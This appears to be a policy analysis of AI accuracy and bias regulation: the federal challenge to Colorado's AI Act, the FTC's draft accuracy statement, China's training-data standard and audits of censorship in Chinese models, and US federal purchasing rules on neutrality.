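The word "unlawful" in the Act's definition gets little attention in the first argument. Because disparate impact law allows a business necessity defence, a lender with an accurate model and no better alternative could have kept a gap in outcomes between groups. The department's best reply is that companies would have had to act before any court had ruled on which gaps were lawful. With $20,000 at stake for each violation, a cautious lender might have removed every gap, much as New Haven discarded its exam results for fear of a lawsuit.

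The exemption is harder to judge. It covered expanding a pool, which could mean advertising a job more widely without giving any applicant an advantage in the final choice. But the wording did not clearly exclude a system that let some people into the pool because of their race. A court suspicious of every racial classification might have struck down the exemption and left the duty of care in place.

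Colorado has not answered either complaint in court, and its leading officials had themselves criticised the Act, though Weiser said in December 2025 that he would go to court if the federal government withheld money from the state because of the Act. So the fullest replies to the federal argument have come in comments on the FTC's proposal.

### The FTC's proposal

The proposal goes back to Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued on December 11, 2025. The order claimed that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the order also directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices applies when a developer alters outputs because of state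 law.

The FTC (2026) published its draft on July 1, after a vote of 2 to 0. The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI companies market their products as tools that give the best answer they can. The draft quotes the companies' own advertising as evidence, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy.
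3. A company that steers its model away from accurate answers without telling users may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with state law.
4. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with federal law and is to that extent preempted, meaning that federal law overrides it.

The FTC's draft policy statement excludes ordinary mistakes. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits.

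That line may be hard to draw from the outputs alone, as an example in xAI's complaint shows. A blogger told four chatbots that a petrol station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get petrol for the car. Only Grok recommended driving. The complaint attributes the other answers to "some form of eco-bias", but those three models may simply have failed to account for the car having to be at the pump. To prove deliberate steering, the FTC would need evidence of how a company trained or instructed its model.

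The fourth step is the weakest. In Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" if it is truthful and makes clear that its model is designed for goals other than the ones consumers expect. A company could then obey both governments by correcting its model as the state required and telling its customers so. The 2024 Act even required developers to publish how they managed the risk of discrimination, although a vague summary might not have satisfied the FTC.

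The choice of target is also odd, because Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out on July 13 in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC knew this, since its draft refers to the state's "recently revised" Act. The revised Act requires documents and notices, which puts much less pressure on a company to alter its model than the old duty of care did. Most of the remaining pressure comes from discrimination laws that are decades older than the AI industry.

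The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed on August 31, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final statement would mainly give the agency's interpretation of the law, and the courts would decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

### Objections from several directions

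State attorneys general replied in a comment that no dataset is neutral and that removing unlawful bias improves a product. The National Consumer Law Center similarly argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy, contrary to more than a decade of research on AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the statement.

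Civil liberties groups were more concerned about who decides what is true. The ACLU (2026) objected to the FTC's use of its powers over unfair and deceptive conduct for this purpose. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) adds the practical complaint that the FTC identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer.

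The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes Colorado's law. Its paper *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* sided with xAI on the central question and held that no government should make developers build its preferred viewpoints into their models, "regardless of which viewpoint it prefers". Applied consistently, that principle also counts against a federal agency that threatens companies over answers it considers ideological.

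Some of these objections conflict with each other. If no dataset is neutral, one cannot show from the facts alone that a corrected model is better than the original, and someone has to say by what standard it is better. If the government must never judge what is true, it will find it hard to enforce even ordinary rules against false advertising. The dispute over accuracy is easier to settle than the one over truth, because a lender's predictions can be checked against what borrowers later do.

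### A test case where the labels are wrong

Suppose a lender has past loans to 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 500 people are in a low-risk band where 10% default, 300 are in a middle band where 30% default, and 200 are in a high-risk band where 70% default. The overall default rate is therefore 28% in both groups. But a debt collector has recorded 90 people in B's middle band as defaulters when they had repaid. The files therefore show a default rate of 60% in that band and 37% for B as a whole.

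The lender's model flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, and it can tell the groups apart by address. Trained on the faulty files, it flags the high-risk band in A but both the middle and high-risk bands in B. The lender then checks the disputed loans against bank statements, corrects the labels and trains the model again. It now flags only the high-risk band in both groups. These are the results for group B:

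| Share of correct predictions for group B | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by what borrowers really did | 68% | 80% |
| Judged by the faulty files | 77% | 71% |

The correction makes the model considerably more accurate, but an auditor who trusted the old files would conclude that it had made the model worse. Likewise, a regulator who measured accuracy against cost could have said that the US health programme's switch to predicting illness suppressed accuracy.

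The attorneys general and the National Consumer Law Center are right about this case. The FTC's theory does not apply, because a customer who expects accurate predictions gets more accurate ones. The Justice Department's first argument also fails, because the lender corrected records and did not adjust anyone's score by race. The department could object only if it treated the decision to look for errors in B's files as discrimination in itself.

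xAI's speech claim is damaged but not defeated. The company could no longer say that the state was forcing it to abandon the truth. It could still say that the First Amendment protects a speaker who prefers to be wrong. That is a respectable argument about a chatbot's opinions, but a lender that refused loans on the basis of false records would find it hard to defend.

### A test case where the labels are right

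Now suppose every record is correct but B has more high-risk people, with 300 in the low band, 300 in the middle and 400 in the high band. The default rates within each band are the same as before, so the base rates are 28% for A and 40% for B. To make the selection rates equal, the lender flags 100 people from A's middle band and stops flagging 100 from B's high band.

| | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Correct predictions overall |
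|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 20% | 40% | 78% |
| Equal selection rates | 30% | 30% | 74% |

The model now makes 520 mistakes instead of 440. Some people in A with a 30% risk of default are refused a loan, while some people in B with a 70% risk get one.

Here the federal argument is largely right about what the correction does. Forcing the rates to be equal lowers accuracy and treats individuals differently because of their group, so the Justice Department would have a strong case against a law that required it. The FTC would have a plausible case against a company that sold the model as the best available predictor of default without mentioning the adjustment. The claim that removing bias improves the product is also wrong here, at least if improving it means making it more accurate. Someone might still defend equal rates by arguing that B's higher risk results from past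 injustice, but that argument is about what the lender owes people, not whether its predictions are correct.

It does not follow that Colorado's law required such a correction, since it prohibited only unlawful disparities. The federal complaint depends on the claim that companies would have overreacted, which nobody can now test because the law never took effect.

Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models doesn't reduce accuracy, so the FTC would have nothing to object to. The Justice Department might still object that race had guided the choice, because its argument is separate from the FTC's.

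A lender sees only the recorded default rates, which are 28% and 37% in the first case and 28% and 40% in the second. It has to check some of the loans to learn which case it is in. The 2024 Act would have legally required developers to investigate such gaps. Companies that read the FTC's proposal cautiously have a reason to leave the files as they are.

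## China's standard: training data screened for socialist core values

Colorado's 2024 law required developers to examine their data for bias but never specified what data would be acceptable. China's national standard for generative AI, in effect since November 1, 2025, is much more specific. It lists 31 kinds of risky content in training data and model outputs, and sets pass rates for checking how much remains. Eight of the 31 kinds are violations of "socialist core values".

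### The regulation behind the standard

The standard supports the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a regulation that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or in-house use. Article 4, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to uphold core socialist values and prohibits content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system and "fake and harmful information". Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex, age, health and other characteristics, including when they select training data.

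Regulators softened Article 7, which covers data quality, before it became law. Under the April 2023 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers had to "be able to ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". A contributor to DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* found this clause striking and thought it might force Chinese developers to build much better filters. The final text only requires providers to take "effective measures" to increase those qualities. If 10% of the statements in a provider's data were false, the provider would have breached the draft, but under the final text it could argue that it complied by reducing the share to 8%. The EU softened the data requirements in its AI Act in a similar way.

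Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports that regulators also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The law firm Han Kun (2023) describes the final Measures as more tolerant of immature services. Regulators changed the list of prohibited content less, removing a reference to upsetting the economic or social order and adding one to harming the nation's image.

The duty to uphold core values applies to providing and using a service, and Article 7 does not mention it. The national standard extends the duty to training data. A newer regulation on AI companions, which took effect on July 15, 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026), directly requires training data for these services to comply with socialist core values (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). When the regulation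 was still a draft, Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described turning this requirement into concrete compliance steps as a major challenge.

### How the standard turns values into tests

The standard's official number is GB/T 45654-2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. But *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, explains that it may become binding in practice, because developers follow it when they prepare the documents they need to register a service with the CAC. In *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), the European standards project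 SESEC also expected such standards to become mandatory.

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern core values and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. For core values, developers only have to look for the eight kinds of content that count as violations, which range from inciting separatism to promoting pornography. They do not have to show that their data express any of the twelve values on the Communist Party's official list, which include prosperity, democracy and patriotism.

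A developer goes through five steps:

1. Sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains any risk from the first four groups.
2. Sample the collected data again, and apply the same limit.
3. Filter all the data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers (models trained to recognise risky content) and human checks.
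4. Check samples of the filtered data, both by hand and with software.
5. Put test questions to the finished model.

These are the pass marks for the last two steps:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| Filtered data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
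| Model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 answers |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 questions | 5% refused at most | 15 refused |

The requirement in the last row limits how crudely a developer can filter training data. The questions that a model must not refuse cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. A developer that deleted every text about ethnic minorities would remove a lot of ethnic hatred from the data, but its model might then lack the information to answer questions about those groups.

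A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), contains the same 5%, 96% and 98% figures. It puts the two pass rates in its main text, whereas GB/T 45654 puts them in an appendix "for reference". It is stricter about fine-tuning data, the smaller and more specialised sets of examples that developers use after the main training. These data should contain no known risky content after filtering. The companion standard only recommends checking that fine-tuning data fit human values and ethics. It also requires developers to assess whether their data are authentic, but sets no pass mark for this.

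### What a passing dataset may contain

Suppose a developer has a trillion words of text, divided into items of equal length. The automated check covers at least 100 billion words and allows 2% of them to fail. If the rest of the data fails at the same rate, the full dataset contains 20 billion words of failing text, equivalent to 200,000 books of 100,000 words each. The manual check allows 4% to fail, which would be 40 billion words.

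A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure the overall failure rate well. If 3% of all items fail, a random sample will almost always pass, and if 5% do, it will almost always miss the pass mark. But the sample is too small to detect rare content reliably. If one item in 10,000 incites violence, the sample has a two-in-three chance of containing no such item, although the full dataset would have 100 million words of them. The standard also sets no separate limit for each risk, so all 160 permitted failures could be of the same kind.

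The automated check can be even less informative if a developer uses the same classifier to filter the data and to test the result. For example, if 50 of 1,000 items are risky and the classifier detects 30 of them, deleting those 30 leaves 20 risky items among 970, or about 2.1%. The same classifier would then detect none of the remaining 20, so the pass rate would be 100%. Human reviewers would find the 20 items, but the data would still pass the manual check.

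The effect of the 5% limit depends on what counts as a source, which under the standard can be a domain name or an open-source dataset. If 6% of a news site's articles are unacceptable, the developer can't use the other 94% either. But if the same site makes up 1% of a large open-source dataset, it adds only 0.06 percentage points to the dataset's share of unacceptable content, and the developer can collect its articles as part of the dataset. The companion standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as Chinese text. Read literally, this allows at most 100 sources per type, which would rule out collecting from thousands of websites unless the developer counts them together.

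A developer can therefore comply without removing all the content the standard lists. It has to pass particular tests, for which it draws the samples, chooses the classifiers and writes the questions itself.

### Who decides what fails

The standard is less exact than these numbers make it look, because reviewers must judge which items fail. The core-values risks include "harming the national image" and undermining social stability, and reviewers might disagree about whether an accurate report on a factory fire does either. The same data would pass at 97% if a reviewer rejected 120 of 4,000 items, but fail at 95% if a stricter one rejected 200.

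The standard requires developers to train and test the people who label data, and to give them written rules. For safety labels, a second person must approve every item. This should make reviewers at the same company more consistent, but another company could write different rules. Developers must also update their keyword list every week and their test questions every month. Bit Wise attributes these updates to changing censorship directives. A dataset could therefore pass in January and fail in June without any changes to the data.

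The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. But a keyword filter cannot distinguish a call to protest from a court judgment or an official condemnation of the protest if all three contain the same name, so a classifier or a person has to do it.

The standard also treats discrimination differently from the laws in the earlier sections. Reviewers look for discriminatory content, such as a sentence that insults women, and do not compare how a model treats different groups. Suppose every engineer in a dataset is "he" and every nurse is "she". Each sentence would probably pass because none is discriminatory on its own, but the model could still learn to associate engineering with men. The must-answer questions about gender might not reveal this, because they only test whether the model refuses.

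### How Chinese models answer political questions

The largest gap between Chinese and other models appears in Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five US models, in 100 separate conversations for each model. The questions concerned events that China had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and topics of blocked Wikipedia pages. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

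| Model | Refused to answer |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five US models | 0% to 2.8% |

Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often, in 8% to 22% of cases, against 6% to 10% for the US models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals between Chinese and US models was much smaller, so general caution or weaker technology cannot explain all of the larger gap on sensitive questions.

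All five US models came from just two families, GPT and Llama. A later audit, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of models matters. It compared four Chinese and four US models on 58 harmful political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between the Chinese and US models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But there are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them would have produced a difference at least that large. When Liu and colleagues left out two of the US models, the difference disappeared.

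Their stronger evidence comes from 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, which they set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place by changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in Beijing or Shanghai than when it was in Washington or Atlanta. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government peacefully. Nothing in the standard's list obviously covers a peaceful pro-government rally, so some developers may be restricting more than the standard requires.

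Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and rated how favourable each description was. They found a division between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at international users.

### Can audits isolate the effect of filtered data?

A model might fail to answer a question because its developer filtered the topic out of the training data or later fine-tuned the model to decline. A separate filter on the finished service might also have blocked the question or the answer. Audits can sometimes detect such a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 through the company's programming interface. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which probably came from software outside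 the model.

Liu and colleagues also found the extra refusals about China among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's service filters. This suggests that the restriction is partly inside the model, but it could have entered through the training data or through fine-tuning.

Pan and Xu tried to test the role of training data by asking the same questions in English. If gaps in China's censored internet were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and US models. The comparison is weaker evidence about the filtering that the standard now requires, because developers must filter text in every language, and a model trained on such data could lack the same information in Chinese and English.

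It is also hard to tell from a model's answers whether it lacks information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but cautions that refusals need not mean intentional censorship. It counted some answers as refusals because they stated that the model had no knowledge of the person. Such answers could result from missing data or from fine-tuning a model to claim ignorance.

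The timing of the audits is also little help in judging the effect of filtering. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu call this suggestive but note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. All the models they tested predate the 2025 standard, and neither audit compared a developer's models from before and after the standard took effect. To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text, as some experiments have done.

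### Safety baseline or censorship

The drafters present the standard as a safety measure. They write in its introduction that generative AI has brought convenience but also many new cybersecurity risks, which make baseline requirements urgent. The companion standard's introduction adds that training data directly determine the quality and safety of a model's output. Chinese industry analysts call this idea "safe in, safe out", according to Bit Wise. Many of the listed risks, such as leaked personal information and unreliable medical advice, would worry regulators anywhere.

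Critics see political control as the main purpose. CSET wrote that an earlier draft primarily aimed to stop AI systems from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025) says the draft companion standard includes censorship of content that presents China in an unflattering light. Bit Wise calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line" and notes that the required keyword list covers only core values and discrimination.

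The details of the tests support the critics. If the aim were only to protect users, developers would need keywords for stolen personal data at least as much as for harm to the national image. The drafters' safety argument justifies filters in general, but it would apply equally well to a list without the political entries. It also doesn't explain why the standard has developers remove accurate text that harms the nation's image, when the Interim Measures require them to make their data more truthful.

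### Doubts about enforcement

Developers run the standard's tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but Bit Wise reported that almost none had done so. The same guide cites an anonymous Beijing tech worker who thinks companies can use forbidden data and hide it from regulators. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

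However, the CAC tests models itself before it lets companies release them. The technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, says provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It advises developers to have their models refuse at least 97% of forbidden questions instead of the standard's 95%, and to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

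Regulators have sometimes looked at data as well. Under the Interim Measures, they can require a provider to explain where its training data came from. According to Pan and Xu, the CAC reported that the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" during a campaign in 2025. But Bit Wise lists three documents that developers must submit to comply with the standard: the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. None of them contains the training data.

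Regulators can therefore check a model's answers much more easily than its data. A developer that filtered its data poorly could still pass the official tests by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain questions or by blocking answers on the finished service. In April 2024, Alibaba, whose cloud division helped to draft the standard, had publicly asked regulators to restrict outputs rather than impose excessive control on training data, except to protect national security, personal information and trade secrets.

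## US federal purchasing rules: language models required to be neutral

In early February 2024 Google added a picture generator to its chatbot Gemini, and about three weeks later it stopped the generator from drawing people. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers had received racially diverse groups, and that users who asked for the US Founding Fathers had received non-white figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024).

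Google blamed its own tuning of the generator. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the company wanted images of football players, or of someone walking a dog, to show a range of people. But the tuning also produced a range of people in historical images where that was plainly inaccurate, and over time the model began to refuse harmless requests as if they were sensitive. On this account, checking the training pictures for errors would not have prevented the problem.

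Historical accuracy also settles only some requests, such as one for German soldiers in 1943, whose appearance is recorded in photographs. No record shows what "a doctor" looks like. Suppose 80% of the doctors in the training pictures are men, compared with 60% of doctors in practice. A generator that copies its data will draw men 80% of the time. A developer could tune it to 60% to match reality, or to 50% so that girls and boys see themselves equally often. Both changes bring the pictures closer to reality, but the second deliberately goes past the real share to serve a different goal.

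### From Gemini to an executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. Its first example is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, though the order does not name Gemini. The order also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements while doing so for other races, and a third that told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

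The order attributes the first case to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan described a reasonable aim that Google had pursued carelessly. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
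- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The order applies to the government's own purchases of AI. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what AI companies sell to everyone else, though the Federal Trade Commission did not show the same hesitation in its later proposal on accuracy. The order covers only language models, so an image generator like the one in its first example falls outside the mandatory rules.

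### What the budget office requires

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued it as memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. The memorandum exempts national security systems, models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses only incidentally. For image generators, agencies should follow the guidance on documents "where practicable".

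M-26-04 repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", but keeps the ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments. If one developer trains a model on newspapers that mostly favour one party and never notices the slant, and another secretly instructs its model to favour the same party, the two models might give identical answers, but only the second developer has clearly broken the ban. That developer could defend itself by publishing the instruction, because the order lets vendors comply by being open about ideological judgments.

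A third developer might notice the slant in the newspapers it trained on and retrain the model to remove it. Because that developer deliberately changed the model's political content, it could face an accusation that the first developer avoids by not checking for slant.

The memorandum relies on documents to reveal such choices. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for them to report answers that violate the principles, and a "card" summarising the model, the system or the data. A vendor can therefore hand over a model card and no data card. If an agency wants more, it can ask about:

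- training steps that affect factual accuracy, and any training done abroad
- system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question
- filters that block certain kinds of output
- the vendor's own tests for bias, and how it ran them
- changes made by a company that resells another developer's model.

None of this sets a standard for training data. The EU requires data to be representative and China's standard sets pass rates, but M-26-04 does neither. It also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, which are the numbers the model has learned from the data.

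Agencies may also ask what a vendor changed to comply with rules from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That covers Chinese content rules, the EU's AI Act and the laws of US states. A company that reduced a bias in its data because Article 10 of the AI Act required it might have to report the change to a US agency. The memorandum does not forbid such changes, but a vendor might reasonably worry about how an official would interpret them.

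Agencies must make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor would then also pay for removing the model. M-26-04 expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director extends it, while the order has no expiry date.

### How agencies have applied the rules

The Energy Department went further than the memorandum. Its May 8 letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), includes a contract clause requiring that a system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This standard applies to the model's behaviour, whatever the developer intended, so the developer with the slanted newspapers could now be in breach. Contractors must test for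 bias, pay to fix any problems the government identifies, and recheck compliance every year. The department can withhold payment if they don't fix a problem in time.

Read literally, the clause can conflict with its own requirement of accuracy. An accurate answer about climate change disfavours the view that human emissions have not warmed the planet, and one about deaths per unit of electricity disfavours the view that nuclear power is more dangerous than coal. The department presumably does not want false answers, but the clause makes no exception for viewpoints that the evidence contradicts.

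The letter also requires tests for demographic bias, citing the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. A contractor must therefore look for differences between groups of people, even though the order that established the policy treats much work on such differences as ideology.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, changed its position twice. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, named DEI as a prohibited dogma and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. It also let the government test a model at any time against the government's own benchmarks, without showing them to the contractor.

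A second draft followed on June 17. It was stricter than the first only on neutrality, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. It required contractors to "ensure" compliance rather than make an effort to comply. The draft dropped the reference to DEI but listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the selection of training data. This was the closest any of these federal texts came to regulating the dataset. A contractor that resold someone else's model would have had to guarantee choices it had not made and perhaps could not inspect.

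Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on October 19. It drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. If the government ends a contract because of a violation, the contractor's bill for removing the model cannot exceed 25% of the order.

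| Text | What it asks about neutrality | How strictly |
|---|---|---|
| M-26-04, December 2025 | No intentional partisan judgments hidden from users | Contract terms and disclosure |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | "Commercial efforts" |
| Energy Department, May 2026 | No systematic favouring of any viewpoint by default | Tests, repairs, withheld payment |
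| GSA draft, June 2026 | No manipulation in favour of ideological dogma | "Ensure" |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Accuracy and objectivity, with no separate ban on ideology | "Reasonable efforts" |

The final clause is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon has issued its own guidance on the two principles, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

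### Three ways to measure political slant

M-26-04 suggests testing a model with paired prompts, and the Energy Department requires this where feasible. The tester writes two requests that differ only in political side, such as one for an essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one for an essay opposing it. A person or another model then compares the answers for length, quality, caveats and refusals. Liu and colleagues used a similar design in their audit of Chinese models, changing only the cities and governments named in a request.

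A small test of this kind proves little. If the left-wing essay is better in 30 of 50 pairs and the right-wing essay in 20, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. With 500 pairs, a split of 300 to 200 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The paired test also measures only consistency, so a model that refused every political request would get a perfect score.

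Another method is to give the model a political questionnaire. The model agrees or disagrees with statements on topics such as taxes and immigration, and the tester places it on a scale from left to right. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but averaging the answers can hide strong opinions. If −2 is firmly left and +2 firmly right, a model that scores −2 on every economic question and +2 on an equal number of social ones will average zero.

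Testers can also ask people from different political parties to rate a model's answers for slant. These ratings can reflect tone and emphasis, which a questionnaire doesn't measure. But they depend on who does the rating, and people may call an answer slanted because it contains a fact they dislike.

These methods can give different results for the same answer. Suppose someone asks whether the government should do more to cut carbon emissions. The model replies that human emissions have warmed the climate and that the right policy depends on how people weigh costs and benefits, then gives two good arguments for each side. A questionnaire would record no position, or a score of zero. But suppose that, on a scale from −3 (left) to +3 (right), Republicans rate the answer −1.2 on average because it says human emissions have warmed the climate, while Democrats rate it +0.4 because it treats the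 two sides as equals. With equal numbers of raters from each party, the average is −0.4, so the answer leans left by this measure.

If the developer deleted the first sentence and the Republican rating rose to −0.4, the average would be zero. The answer would then pass both tests but leave out a well-established, relevant fact. The average would also not show that neither party had rated the answer as neutral.

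### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Better tests would not remove the difficulty, according to Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no model can achieve it completely:

1. The idea of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
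2. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are political views too.
3. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's true intention is hidden.

They also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. The people who choose the training data and rate the model's answers may pass on their own biases. Because a language model's answers vary randomly, a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

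The fourth reason poses the biggest problem for M-26-04, because its ban depends on what a developer intended. As in other areas of law, internal documents can provide evidence of intent, and so can system prompts, but a slant that comes from thousands of small decisions about data may leave no such evidence. The first two reasons matter less to a purchasing officer. A commitment to civility may favour some values, but the officer can still check whether a model helps Democrats and Republicans equally well with campaign speeches.

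Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways developers can still approximate it. They judge each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and users' control over what information they get.

| Technique | What happens | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
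| Avoidance | It gives related information but no direct answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whatever it knows about the user | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
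| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings are available | Safety, clarity |

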